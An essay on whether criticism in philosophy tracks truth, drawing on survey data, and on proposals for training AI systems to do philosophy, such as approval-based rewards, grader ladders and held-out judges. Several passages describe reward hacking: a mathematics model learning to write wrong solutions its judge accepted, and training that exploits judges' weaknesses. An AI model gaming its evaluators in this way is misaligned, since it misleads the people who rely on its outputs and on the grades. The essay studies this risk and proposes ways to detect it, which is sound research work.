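Professional rewards depend on novelty and fashion as well as quality. A young philosopher could not build a career on agreeing with the right account of free will if somebody had already published it. Work on an unfashionable topic has few chances of being cited, because few people are working on that topic. Editors have a large influence on which topics are fashionable. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, examine two important episodes in twentieth-century philosophy that centred on changes of editorial policy at the journal Mind. According to one Daily Nous reader, Mind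 once went almost forty years without publishing a paper in aesthetics, though somebody probably wrote a good one in that time.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about metaphilosophy, worries about status games, contests for rank in which the other players decide what earns it. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed him about how such games distort morally important decisions, including decisions about AI. In his 2021 post *Morality is Scary*, he suggested that status games shape most people's morality. He treated moral philosophers as a partial exception, because they suspect they are confused and try to correct their beliefs by reasoning.

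On philosophy's largest questions, little stops the whole profession from rewarding a mistake. Chess players and physicists also compete for status, but a lost game or a failed experiment can embarrass even the most admired of them.

### Approval as a reward

A model that predicts people's preferences, and so supplies the reward for another model, learns from pairs of texts by giving each one a score *r*. In a common version, the probability that people prefer text A to text B is

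1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Equal scores predict that A will win half the time, and a lead of 1 for A predicts that A will win 73 percent of the time. For philosophy, each pair could be an accepted and a rejected submission, or a much-cited and a little-cited paper.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, did something similar with scientific papers. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and had similar dates, but one had significantly more citations. Their judge model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 if it chose the more cited one and 0 otherwise.

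Training raised the accuracy of their best judge from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. It did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. The training also improved its predictions of measures other than citation counts. Without further training, it predicted which of two conference submissions had better review scores 88.5 percent of the time, up from 76.8 percent before the original training. Its accuracy at predicting online attention rose from 78.1 to 86.3 percent.

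The judge was given only the papers' titles and abstracts, so it could not have checked whether the papers were right. In one example, it favoured a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating data partly because such algorithms stay useful for longer, which is a sensible reason to expect more citations. In philosophy, however, an abstract that claims a counterexample to a famous theory reads much the same whether or not the counterexample works. A judge trained in this way could learn which topics and claims attract attention but almost nothing about which arguments succeed.

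Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model wrote several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other AI systems preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5 percent of the time. When the reward came from a judge with no training on citations, the figure was 73 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning from the scientific community. Nobody tested whether the ideas worked.

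Averaging over a community also hides its divisions. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) reports that researchers disagreed about which proposal they preferred in the same pairs, and that a model of the whole population only partly captured individual tastes. Philosophers are at least as divided. A reward averaged over all of them would favour the largest school, or papers bland enough to offend nobody. As with comments on students' drafts, developers could instead record each school's verdict separately and give more weight to arguments that impress opponents.

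### Philosophy that AI systems write and referee

Philosophy written with AI assistance is already being published. In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026), Noichl describes running an AI-text detector on 11,957 published philosophy papers. He estimates that 12 percent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He set the detector to flag 1 percent of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which appeared before ChatGPT, so false alarms at that rate could explain only about one of the 12 percentage points. The estimate depends on the detector and its threshold, and it covers the use of AI for translation and polishing as well as for writing whole papers.

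The best-documented case is an article that Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, published in Philosophy & Public Affairs in July 2026. Goldstein supplied the thesis and Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the text. In his account, which bubbles.town reposted from Daily Nous, he compares himself to a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a doctoral student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. According to Svensson's Swedish opinion piece *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (2026), the article names Goldstein as its only author because the publisher does not allow AI authors.

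PJIP put the journal's acceptance rate at 3.3 percent in 2023, so publication there would normally be strong evidence that philosophers thought well of a paper. But the journal knew how Goldstein had written this article, and it published the article partly to start a debate, as Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking*. The case shows that a philosopher and a model can together produce work that a leading journal is willing to print, but not how the model would do without Goldstein's choice of thesis and his corrections.

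AI systems have probably refereed philosophy too. In Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, an American doctoral student describes two reports on a paper that a well-known journal rejected. One referee recommended rejection. The other was generally positive, suggested substantial revisions and gave very detailed feedback. The student later concluded from the second report's style and from detection programs that an AI system had written it, but nobody has confirmed this. Some publishers forbid referees from uploading manuscripts to AI systems or using them to write reports.

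A reader of the same post had tried Claude Opus 4.6 on a rough draft that did not discuss a major body of literature. The model missed the gap, raised trivial worries and called the paper publishable after minor revisions. Newer models may do better, but a referee that is too lenient is a poor source of reward, because a model in training can earn high scores without improving its arguments.

AI-written papers also change the value of approval. Readers have long treated fluent prose and command of the literature as signs of a competent author, because both used to take years to acquire. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, is quoted in Weinberg's *New* (2026) as saying that AI systems can now produce a "superficially-plausible philosophy paper" in one go. Schwitzgebel argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) that knowing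 a human philosopher wrote a text is some evidence that it deserves attention, because experts' choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not be aware of. This evidence will become weaker as models improve.

### Plausibility and truth

Dai has a more general objection to using approval as a reward. He argues that people begin philosophy confused, and that what they come to find plausible depends on where they start and what they read first. Followers of analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy, for example, find incompatible views highly plausible. If developers train an AI system to give the answers that people find most plausible, it may end up with any of several philosophies, and there is little assurance that it will be the true one.

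Training can also stop plausibility from being evidence of truth. Suppose one philosophical theory in ten is true, and that 30 percent of true theories and 5 percent of false ones seem flawless to a careful reader. A theory that seems flawless then has a 40 percent chance of being true. If a system learns to make any theory seem flawless, the reader's approval no longer distinguishes true theories from false ones, and the chance falls back to 10 percent. The mathematics model had begun to do this when it learned to write wrong solutions that its judge accepted.

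Dai therefore prefers to train systems in a way that does not directly aim at plausibility, to have an independent reason to expect them to be good at philosophy, and to use plausibility only to check for errors. Ideally, he thinks, people would first understand what philosophical reasoning is and why it works, and then design the training accordingly.

The most serious reply is that nobody can avoid relying on plausibility. A philosopher working alone also produces ideas and keeps the ones that seem best. Training a model to imitate philosophers or to be consistent still relies on plausibility, because people's sense of what is plausible shaped the philosophers' texts and decides which inconsistencies matter. Even Dai's independent reason for trusting a system would have to seem plausible to somebody. On this view, the real danger is that a powerful AI system may be much better at producing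 convincing arguments than its judges are at finding the flaws, whereas a philosopher who judges her own ideas is exactly as clever as their author.

This reply is right that plausibility must play some role, but it does not answer Dai's point about confusion. Two equally able philosophers from the same school can sincerely convince each other of something false. The amount of searching also matters, because a philosopher may consider a few dozen versions of an argument, while a training process can try millions and keep whatever appeals most to the judge, even for reasons unrelated to truth.

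Developers can still follow part of Dai's advice by keeping some judges out of training. They could use citations and the verdicts of one group of philosophers as the reward, and occasionally show the system's work to philosophers from other traditions, whose opinions never affect the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the second group becomes less impressed, the system is probably exploiting the first group's weaknesses. This test cannot detect a mistake that both groups find plausible.

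## Whether slow convergence shows that the feedback is weak

Tutors, seminar audiences and referees have criticised philosophers' arguments for generations, yet philosophers still disagree about free will, the mind and the basis of morality. Many people conclude that the criticism does not lead anyone to the truth. Their argument runs:

1. If philosophy's feedback tracked truth well, philosophers would by now largely agree on the main questions.
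2. They do not largely agree on the main questions.
3. Therefore, philosophy's feedback tracks truth poorly.

The argument is valid. It starts from what philosophers have achieved, so unlike the developmental challenge, it doesn't depend on comparing them with nurses or chess players. Surveys can test the second premise, but the first is harder to test because people can fail to agree for many reasons.

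### What philosophers believe

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports a 2009 survey of 99 leading philosophy departments. Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 philosophers to answer 30 questions, and 931 (47 percent) did. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a second survey, from 2020, with 100 questions. They invited 7,685 philosophers from more countries, and 1,785 (23 percent) took part. About 80 percent of the participants belonged to the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities.

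The table gives some of the 2020 results. It counts everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The external world | It exists and people can know about it, 80% | Everything is mental, 7% |
| Entering a machine that gives a lifetime of pleasant illusions | Would not enter, 77% | Would enter, 13% |
| God | Does not exist, 67% | Exists, 19% |
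| Free will | Exists even if causes guarantee every choice, 59% | Exists only because they do not, 19%; does not exist, 11% |
| The mind | Is physical, 52% | Is not physical, 32% |
| Abstract objects such as numbers | Do not exist, 42% | Exist, 38% |
| The basis of ethics | Virtue, 37% | Duty, 32%; consequences, 31% |

Respondents agreed more on a few of the more specialised questions. For example, 82 percent thought abortion permissible in the first three months of pregnancy. But no more than 22 percent favoured any one interpretation of quantum mechanics.

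These figures limit how often philosophers can be right. If one of the answers offered is true, the share of philosophers who hold it cannot be larger than the share who hold the most popular answer. That share averaged 48 percent across the 30 questions asked in 2009, so philosophers would have given the true answer only 48 percent of the time even if the most popular answer had always been true. Some of the others had no opinion or rejected the choice.

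Three quarters of the philosophers invited to the 2020 survey did not respond, so those who did may be unusual. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the results to match everyone invited by gender and specialism, and few figures moved by more than three points. Nobody knows whether the respondents differed in other ways, but the bias would have to be very large to hide a consensus on free will or the mind.

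Agreement did not grow noticeably between the surveys. Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 answers with those of 648 philosophers from similar departments in the later survey. Support for the view that "knows" has the same standards in every conversation fell from 31 to 21 percent, one of the largest changes. Support changed little on the bigger questions. The most popular view of free will rose from 59 to 63 percent, atheism rose from 73 to 74 percent, and the view that the mind is physical stayed at 57 percent. Across the 29 questions they compared, the most popular answer of 2009 lost support on 18 and gained support on 11. Some of the losses may come from a change in the questionnaire that made it easier to endorse several answers at once.

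If years of work on a question brought people closer to the truth, specialists should agree with each other more than other philosophers do. The 2009 survey gives mixed evidence. The following figures leave out people who gave none of the main answers.

| Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| God does not exist | 21% | 87% |
| Political philosophy: egalitarianism | 77% | 56% |
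| Aesthetic value is objective | 74% | 54% |
| Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice: take both boxes | 70% | 59% |
| Laws of nature only summarise what happens | 46% | 28% |
| What justifies a belief is always accessible to the believer | 51% | 35% |

Specialists were more united than their colleagues about politics, beauty and Newcomb's problem, but more divided about laws of nature and justification. These are among the largest differences in the survey, and the average was only 9 points. Specialists' views on God probably reflect who chooses to study the philosophy of religion, since believers have more reason to take it up. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data cannot show whether specialising changes people's views or their views lead them to specialise.

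### Progress that the surveys miss

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers uses the first survey to argue for a careful version of the second premise. He thinks philosophers have made several kinds of progress, but have converged on true answers to the big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. He counts a question as big if it seemed big at the start of a period, because questions settled during the period no longer seem big by its end.

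Chalmers's clearest comparison is with mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 open problems, and by Chalmers's count mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have still not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert could pick problems precise enough for a proof to settle. But philosophers can seldom state their problems that precisely, which is part of what needs explaining.

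Other philosophers think the pessimists overlook what philosophy has already solved. Daniel Stoljar gives two famous examples in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*. René Descartes argued in the seventeenth century that thought cannot be a feature of matter. He assumed that matter is just extension in space, which geometry seemed to explain completely. Later philosophers and scientists decided that matter is something that fills space. What fills it is an open question, so nobody has the complete grasp of matter that Descartes's argument needs. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past observations never make it rational to expect anything of the future. According to Stoljar, Hume assumed that evidence supports a conclusion only by logically guaranteeing it, and nearly all philosophers now reject that assumption.

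Philosophers still argue about the mind and about induction, but Stoljar thinks they are arguing about new problems, just as a historian who explains the Second World War by the First can then ask what caused the First. The new question doesn't make the original explanation worthless. Many philosophical problems consist of three plausible claims that cannot all be true, and the only way to solve such a problem is to reject one of them, so Stoljar doesn't accept that rejecting an assumption is merely negative progress.

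Stoljar's examples are good evidence that philosophers can find a bad assumption and permanently abandon it, but weaker evidence that philosophy's own feedback led them to do so. Physicists did much to change people's minds about matter, so that correction came partly from outside philosophy. Rejecting the demand for a logical guarantee also doesn't answer Hume's argument that any appeal to what is probable already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

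Bryan Frances, in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, argues that philosophers agree on thousands of claims that nobody thinks to include in a survey. He sorts them into three groups:

- Some concern reasons. For example, the view that only the present exists faces a serious challenge from general relativity.
- Some are basic, such as that people can have excellent evidence for a false belief. They seem trivial to philosophers, but Frances says that few of them are obvious to beginners.
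- Some are conditional. A philosopher may deny that anybody knows anything, but still agree that if there is knowledge, some of it does not come from experience.

Frances blames the disagreement in the 2009 survey entirely on the choice of questions, and thinks physicists could easily list 30 questions on which they are just as divided. But he concedes that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the research questions of 1915, and that philosophers in 1915 rarely knew the answers to those of 1815. He accepts that this is not true of physics, chemistry or biology.

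Nobody has checked most of his examples. He guesses that more than 90 percent of philosophers would accept each of the basic claims about knowledge, but philosophers are poor judges of what their colleagues think. When Bourget and Chalmers asked people to predict the results of the 2009 survey, the predictions were usually quite inaccurate. In 2020, 24 percent of those who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge chose justified true belief, even though Chalmers, like many others, says philosophers have converged on the view that knowledge is more than that. Some of them may have meant justified true belief with an extra condition, although they could have chosen "other analysis" instead.

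The second premise is therefore true of the big questions but probably false of many smaller ones, especially those about which objections a theory has to answer. Philosophers may, however, agree on fewer of these smaller questions than Frances supposes.

### How quickly good feedback would produce agreement

The first premise is true only if good feedback would have produced agreement by now. Whether it would have depends on how often people change their minds and whether they change them in the right direction.

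Suppose a question has two possible answers. Each year a proportion *c* of the people who hold the false answer switch to the true one, and a proportion *d* of those who hold the true answer switch to the false one. The share who hold the true answer then moves towards

*c* / (*c* + *d*).

Suppose that each year 2 percent of the philosophers who hold a false answer switch to the true one, and 0.5 percent of those who hold the true answer switch away from it. Eventually 80 percent will hold the true answer, but if they start out evenly divided, only 57 percent will hold it after eleven years. If both rates are a fifth as high, philosophers are still four times as likely to switch to the truth as away from it, but only 52 percent will hold the true answer after eleven years and 69 percent after two centuries. Two surveys eleven years apart therefore can't easily distinguish feedback that favors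 the truth but seldom changes minds from feedback that doesn't favor any answer.

There is some reason to think that philosophers change their minds slowly. In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) draws on psychological research on "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligence does not seem to protect people from this bias. Philosophers do sometimes abandon a view they are known for, as Frank Jackson did with his argument against physicalism, but Smith thinks this is fairly rare.

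Philosophers are also reluctant to accept a conclusion on someone else's word. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) calls this odd because philosophers, like scientists, have divided their big questions into small technical ones, which seems to make sense only if they rely on each other's findings. A chemist can use a colleague's measurement without repeating it. If philosophers insist on checking every argument themselves, one of them could solve a problem and the rest could remain as divided as before.

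### Other explanations for the disagreement

Convergence may be slow because philosophy's questions are harder than those of science. Chalmers discusses Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen's suggestion that humans are not clever enough to answer them. If difficulty were the whole explanation, philosophers should mostly treat the big questions as open, whatever they privately suspect, and should agree soon after somebody finds a solution, as mathematicians usually do. But only 11 percent of the philosophers in the 2020 survey gave an answer about free will other than the three main ones. Many of the rest only leaned towards their answer, so they may have been less sure than this figure suggests.

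How hard a problem is can also depend on feedback. A problem can be hard because its solution is long, or because no one can tell which attempted solution has worked. Someone who says that free will is hard in the second sense has accepted that the feedback is weak.

Philosophers often explain slow convergence by saying that settled questions leave the field. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy once people had better methods for answering their questions, so philosophy keeps whatever remains unsettled. If so, a list of the big questions of 1809 should now contain many that other disciplines have answered. Chalmers thinks it would contain some, but too few to bring philosophy close to the sciences. Psychologists, for example, have not settled how the mind is related to the body. The explanation also fits the argument it is meant to answer, that slow convergence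 shows weak feedback, because the questions that left were mostly those for which people had found a better way to check their answers.

Philosophers may also disagree because their careers reward novelty. If they disagreed only for show, they should agree much more in anonymous surveys. The surveys were anonymous by default, and respondents still disagreed, though people may come to believe what they have spent years defending. But scientists also gain reputations by overturning accepted views, and Chalmers doubts that professional rewards alone could explain why biologists agree about the human genome while philosophers disagree about the mind.

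Some of the questions may have no determinate answer. Perhaps nothing makes beauty objective or subjective, or perhaps two philosophers mean different things by "free will" and are both right. Slow convergence on such questions would not show that the feedback is weak. If this explanation is correct, the people who know a question best should be the most likely to reject it, and disputes over words should disappear once everyone defines their terms. The first prediction has modest support. Specialists in the 2009 survey rejected the choice of answers 15 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for other philosophers. Their rate was highest, at 39 percent, for the choice between empiricism and rationalism.

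The second prediction has less support. Chalmers thinks that disputes about free will and language are partly verbal, but that clarifying the terms often leaves a real disagreement. The explanation also has trouble explaining why philosophers still disagree about whether some questions have objective answers. If moral questions have none, moral realists are wrong, and philosophers should have been able to discover this. Yet in 2020, 62 percent of philosophers were moral realists and 26 percent were anti-realists.

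Michael Hannon and James Nguyen argue in "Understanding Philosophy" that philosophy's main intellectual aim is understanding, which philosophers can achieve without finding true answers. This would explain why a hiring committee can admire a candidate's work without asking whether the candidate's theory is true. In the University of Leeds' *What is the point of philosophy?*, the philosopher Helen Beebee takes a similar view. She thinks philosophers can produce several viable theories of a subject but have no hope of finding out which is true. In her view, they gain an understanding of the theories, what motivates them, and their strengths and weaknesses.

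Many philosophers seem sympathetic to Hannon and Nguyen's view that philosophy aims at understanding. In a 2020 survey about the most important aims of philosophy, 56 percent included understanding and 42 percent included truth or knowledge. Chalmers replies that most analytic philosophers put forward claims as true and argue for them, and that understanding alone is less than many of them first hoped for. Even if Hannon and Nguyen are right, their view only changes the standard for judging the feedback. Someone who wants to know whether the mind is physical still has no reason to trust a philosopher's answer. But their view does predict that philosophers should get better at explaining the theories they reject. Researchers could test this by asking dualists to write the best case for physicalism and having physicalists grade it.

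### Criticism that leaves the starting points alone

The explanation that best fits the surveys is that philosophical criticism tests inferences much better than premises. Chalmers observes that nearly every philosophical argument for a strong conclusion has a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. For example, someone who believes in God can answer an argument from suffering by saying that God is good but not all-powerful. Criticism of this kind leads both sides to replace crude versions of their theories with refined ones, but they still disagree.

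If this is right, philosophers should agree about what follows from what and which objections matter, but still disagree about what to believe. Frances's lists roughly fit this pattern. His conditional claims are about what follows from a theory and his claims about reasons are about what counts against it, but neither kind is about whether the theory is true.

The origin of the different starting points is less clear. Some depend on education. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his contemporaries at Oxford believed in the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while most of those who studied at Harvard did not. But the influence of background seems small on average. In the 2009 survey, no background factor, such as age, gender or nationality, had an average correlation with philosophical views above about 0.09,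 a correlation that accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation.

Philosophers don't fall into a few camps either. Among philosophers surveyed in 2020, atheists were much more likely than theists to think the mind is physical, but the ten most informative answers together explained only 12 percent of the variation in the others. If philosophers disagree because they have different starting points, there must be a great many starting points.

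This explanation gives a reason why criticism does little to lead philosophers to true answers on the big questions. But on this account, slow convergence doesn't reflect badly on their skill at arguing, because two people who reason perfectly from different premises will go on disagreeing. Slow convergence is therefore fairly good evidence that philosophers get weak feedback on their answers, but hardly any evidence that the feedback on their reasoning is weak.

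### Agreement that comes from conformity

Faster convergence would not prove that the feedback had improved. Nearly all philosophers in medieval Europe agreed that God exists, but denying it was dangerous, so their agreement is weak evidence that their arguments were good. A department could reach a consensus on free will within a few years by hiring only people who share the chair's opinion, much as developers could make AI systems agree by training them on the same books.

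Smith works out when agreement is a sign of truth, using a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people vote on a question with two answers, and each independently has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. With *p* at 0.55, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 percent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 percent of the time. With *p* at 0.45, the majority in a group of 1,001 is almost certainly wrong.

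Smith thinks philosophers are independent enough, since they rarely adopt a view just because someone else does. She has doubts about *p*, the probability that any one of them is right. If people mostly reason their way back to what they already believed, the profession will be right about a question only when most of its members happened to start with the right view, and usually nobody can tell whether they did. She concludes that agreement among philosophers often gives us no reason to believe what they agree on.

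This is somewhat overstated. Chalmers notes that an argument can persuade people who had no opinion even when it doesn't persuade a committed opponent. If good arguments persuade undecided people a little more often than bad ones do, then *p* could be slightly above one half, and a large majority would be some evidence of truth. Smith herself thinks agreement may be informative on narrow, abstract questions where few people start with a strong opinion.

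She may also overestimate how independently philosophers form their views. The distinction between truths of meaning and truths about the world was unpopular for decades after W. V. Quine attacked it in 1951, and Chalmers thinks Quine's power in the profession and influence on graduate students had something to do with that. By 2009, 65 percent of philosophers accepted the distinction. Someone measuring progress by agreement in the 1960s might have counted its rejection as progress.

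Whether a trend towards agreement looks like progress also depends on the observer's own views. Physicalism about the mind has become the majority opinion, but *The P Word*, in Philosophy Now, says that it is probably false and that Chalmers thinks so too. On that view, further convergence on physicalism would make philosophers less reliable.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

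Agreement between traditions that had little contact would be much better evidence than agreement within one, because conformity could not easily explain it. For example, in the eighth century the Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined someone who sees a dark cloud, takes it for smoke and concludes that there is a fire. Somebody has in fact just lit a fire to roast meat, but it is not smoking yet, and the cloud is a swarm of insects attracted by the smell of the meat. Dharmottara denied that this person knows there is a fire, and Gettier reached the same verdict about similar cases almost twelve centuries later. Historians could look for more such matches, and should also count the failures to match. A match could still come from a mistake that all human beings tend to make.

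Researchers could test the explanation about starting points by giving philosophers with opposing views the same arguments about free will and asking them to mark doubtful premises and invalid steps. If the explanation is right, the two sides should largely agree about which steps are invalid and disagree about which premises are doubtful. If each side instead found invalid steps mainly in arguments against its own position, even the feedback on reasoning would be weaker than it seems.

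The existing surveys could also be used to count how many philosophers switched positions in each direction. Among people who answered both times, most positions had a net gain or loss of less than two points, which Bourget and Chalmers take to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. But if a tenth of the supporters of each of two equally popular theories had switched to the other, the totals would have stayed the same. Counting the switches would show whether opinion is stable because few people move or because they move both ways at about the same rate. If few people move, the feedback might still be good but slow, whereas frequent movement both ways would suggest that it has little direction.

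The most direct test would use questions that philosophers once debated and scientists later settled. If philosophical opinion was already moving towards the right answer before the decisive evidence arrived, then criticism was leading philosophers towards the truth without that evidence. The history of atomism is discouraging. Some ancient Greek philosophers argued that matter consists of tiny particles moving in empty space, which was closer to the truth than their rivals' views, but the rivals had more followers for most of the next two thousand years.

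## Training AI systems beyond the level of their human judges

Philosophers have not settled their big questions by criticising each other, so an AI system that learns from their verdicts may just inherit their disagreements. Some people still think AI systems could become better philosophers than anyone who trains them. They have proposed several ways to train such systems, and each depends on an assumption that researchers could at least partly test.

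### What current systems can do

Weinberg (2026) reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results* that OpenAI released 337 results on open problems in mathematics in early October 2026, using an average of about three hours of computing per result. In the same week, Strohmaier (2026) wrote in *AI for Philosophy* that there was still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. Part of the reason for this contrast may be that mathematicians can agree that somebody has solved a problem, whereas philosophers would probably argue about whether a system had solved the problem of free will, even if it had.

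Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, is optimistic about AI in philosophy, but he finds that models write badly and dwell on minor technical points. A philosopher and referee commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) said that AI-written submissions often contain an interesting idea, but that somebody still needs to write a good paper about it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students.

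Philosophers' impressions of AI systems may reflect changing standards. Weinberg (2026) describes in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* how Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophers for three years. The philosophers gave AI systems more and more credit for formal competence, but became stricter about what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. The study is too small to show whether they got better at seeing what the systems lacked or raised their standards whenever a system met them.

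In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to measure one philosophical ability directly. They reasoned that people can agree about the merits of an argument more easily than about its conclusion, so they collected 951 critiques of short texts, mostly on philosophical topics, and had experts score each critique from 0 to 1. The experts considered, among other things, how central the point under attack was and how well the attack succeeded.

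One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline and that Aunt Dahlia is right about everything she believes. The conclusion is that Bertie has this duty.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only describes what somebody believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A correct critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave that critique scores close to 1. Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 and called it excellent.

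Most models did better than this example suggests. For each pair of critiques of the same text, a model that ranked them in the wrong order received a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's scores. Guessing produced an average penalty of 0.173. GPT-3.5, a much older model, averaged 0.158, and GPT-5, the best model tested, averaged 0.080. Current models would presumably do better still. But the results mostly measure agreement with one expert, Emery Cooper, and a model could reduce its penalty somewhat by noticing style. AI systems wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, and the researchers' own long critiques were nearly always strong.

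Models also seem good at some parts of moral reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that they identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. An earlier test, MoReBench, had found them limited when researchers scored their reasoning against human marking schemes.

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell are running a broader test, a competition for essays written mainly by AI systems (Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves (announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*). Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that the panel leans towards technical areas of philosophy, where models may do better. The rules allow some human guidance, and entrants can presumably generate many drafts and submit the best, so a winning essay will partly reflect the entrant's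 taste.

All of these assessments test skill in argument. None could show that a system is right about free will, including the competition, whose judges disagree about many of the big questions.

### The ladder of evaluators

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan in which philosophers grade AI systems and developers train the systems to earn better grades. Once a system does better philosophy than its graders, it grades the next system, and so on. The graders are supposed to reward skill and ignore whether they agree with the conclusions.

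The plan works only if people can recognise philosophy that is better than their own, and they often seem able to. Many readers of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote about ethics and personal identity, can tell that his work is very good although they could not have written it.

These readers can check Parfit's distinctions, as people can check the answer to the card puzzle once someone explains it, but they can't check whether his premises are true. Most of them also knew before opening the book that other philosophers admired him. A better test would ask them to pick out his best unpublished pages from a pile of competent ones with the names removed. Claude Opus 4 failed a small test of this kind when it praised the critique of Aunt Dahlia, and a system trained on such a grader's scores would learn to write more critiques like it.

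Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ability to recognise better work might run out at some level, but thinks it would be surprising if it stopped abruptly. A gradual decline would also limit the ladder, however. Let *g* be the margin by which the first graders can recognise work above their own level, and suppose each new grader's margin is a fraction *k* of the previous one. If every step uses the whole margin, the total climb is

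*g* + *gk* + *gk*² + … = *g* / (1 − *k*).

If the first margin is *g* and the margin halves at each step, the ladder rises at most 2*g* above the human graders, however many steps it has. If the margin shrinks by a tenth at each step, the limit is 10*g*. The ladder can rise without limit only if the margins don't shrink, or shrink more slowly than by any fixed fraction per step.

Developers could look for such a decline in mathematics. They could start with weak graders, build a ladder without using the correct answers, and compare the grades at every level with those answers. The experiments on debate between models tested roughly one step. If the grades stopped matching the correct answers after three steps in mathematics, where an expert can verify a proof, there would be little reason to expect better results in philosophy.

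Even if the ladder kept rising, it might not lead to true answers. Graders who reward only skill could end up with a Kantian and a utilitarian who are equally brilliant. Bentham's Bulldog recognises this danger but suggests that enough philosophical competence might reveal which moral theory is true, just as anyone who becomes competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true. But biologists became competent partly by studying fossils and breeding animals, and the ladder provides no comparable evidence.

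### Choosing rules of reasoning by their results

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has proposed using ground truth where it exists. As Bentham's Bulldog explains it, developers would build several AI systems far more capable than any human and give each a different "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for forming beliefs. One set might favor intuitions about cases, another general principles, and a third simplicity over fitting every observation. Developers would compare the systems on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about philosophy.

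This approach resembles Bach's suggestion that philosophers get a feel for good theories from everyday successes and failures, but the AI systems would have a far longer record of these, which developers could inspect. The approach depends on good reasoning transferring from questions people can check to questions they can't.

Researchers can at least measure judgment where results are available. For example, they could ask a model and several human experts to choose experiments for the same research problem, have the same program run all the experiments, and compare how much computing power each participant needed to reach a good result.

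Choosing a promising experiment is somewhat like choosing a promising line of argument, and experts struggle to state rules for either. But an experiment produces a result that shows whether it was worth running. Nobody has tested whether skill at choosing experiments carries over to philosophy, and a direct test would need answers that philosophers lack. Researchers could partly test this by checking whether models that improve at choosing experiments also get better at rating philosophical critiques.

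The limited evidence is mixed. In Cooper and colleagues' ranking, newer and larger models were generally better at rating critiques, as one would expect if general ability transfers. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, and sometimes made the ratings worse. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, and that it does not transfer well to philosophy.

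How much Shulman's plan would achieve depends on the correlation *r* between a constitution's performance on checkable questions and its performance on uncheckable ones. Suppose developers compare 100 constitutions whose scores follow a bell curve. The one that does best on the checkable questions will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average on them, and its expected score on the uncheckable ones is about 2.5*r* standard deviations above average. This is a large advantage if *r* is 0.5, but only a quarter of a standard deviation if *r* is 0.1. Developers could measure the correlation between performance in mathematics and forecasting, but not between either of them and metaphysics.

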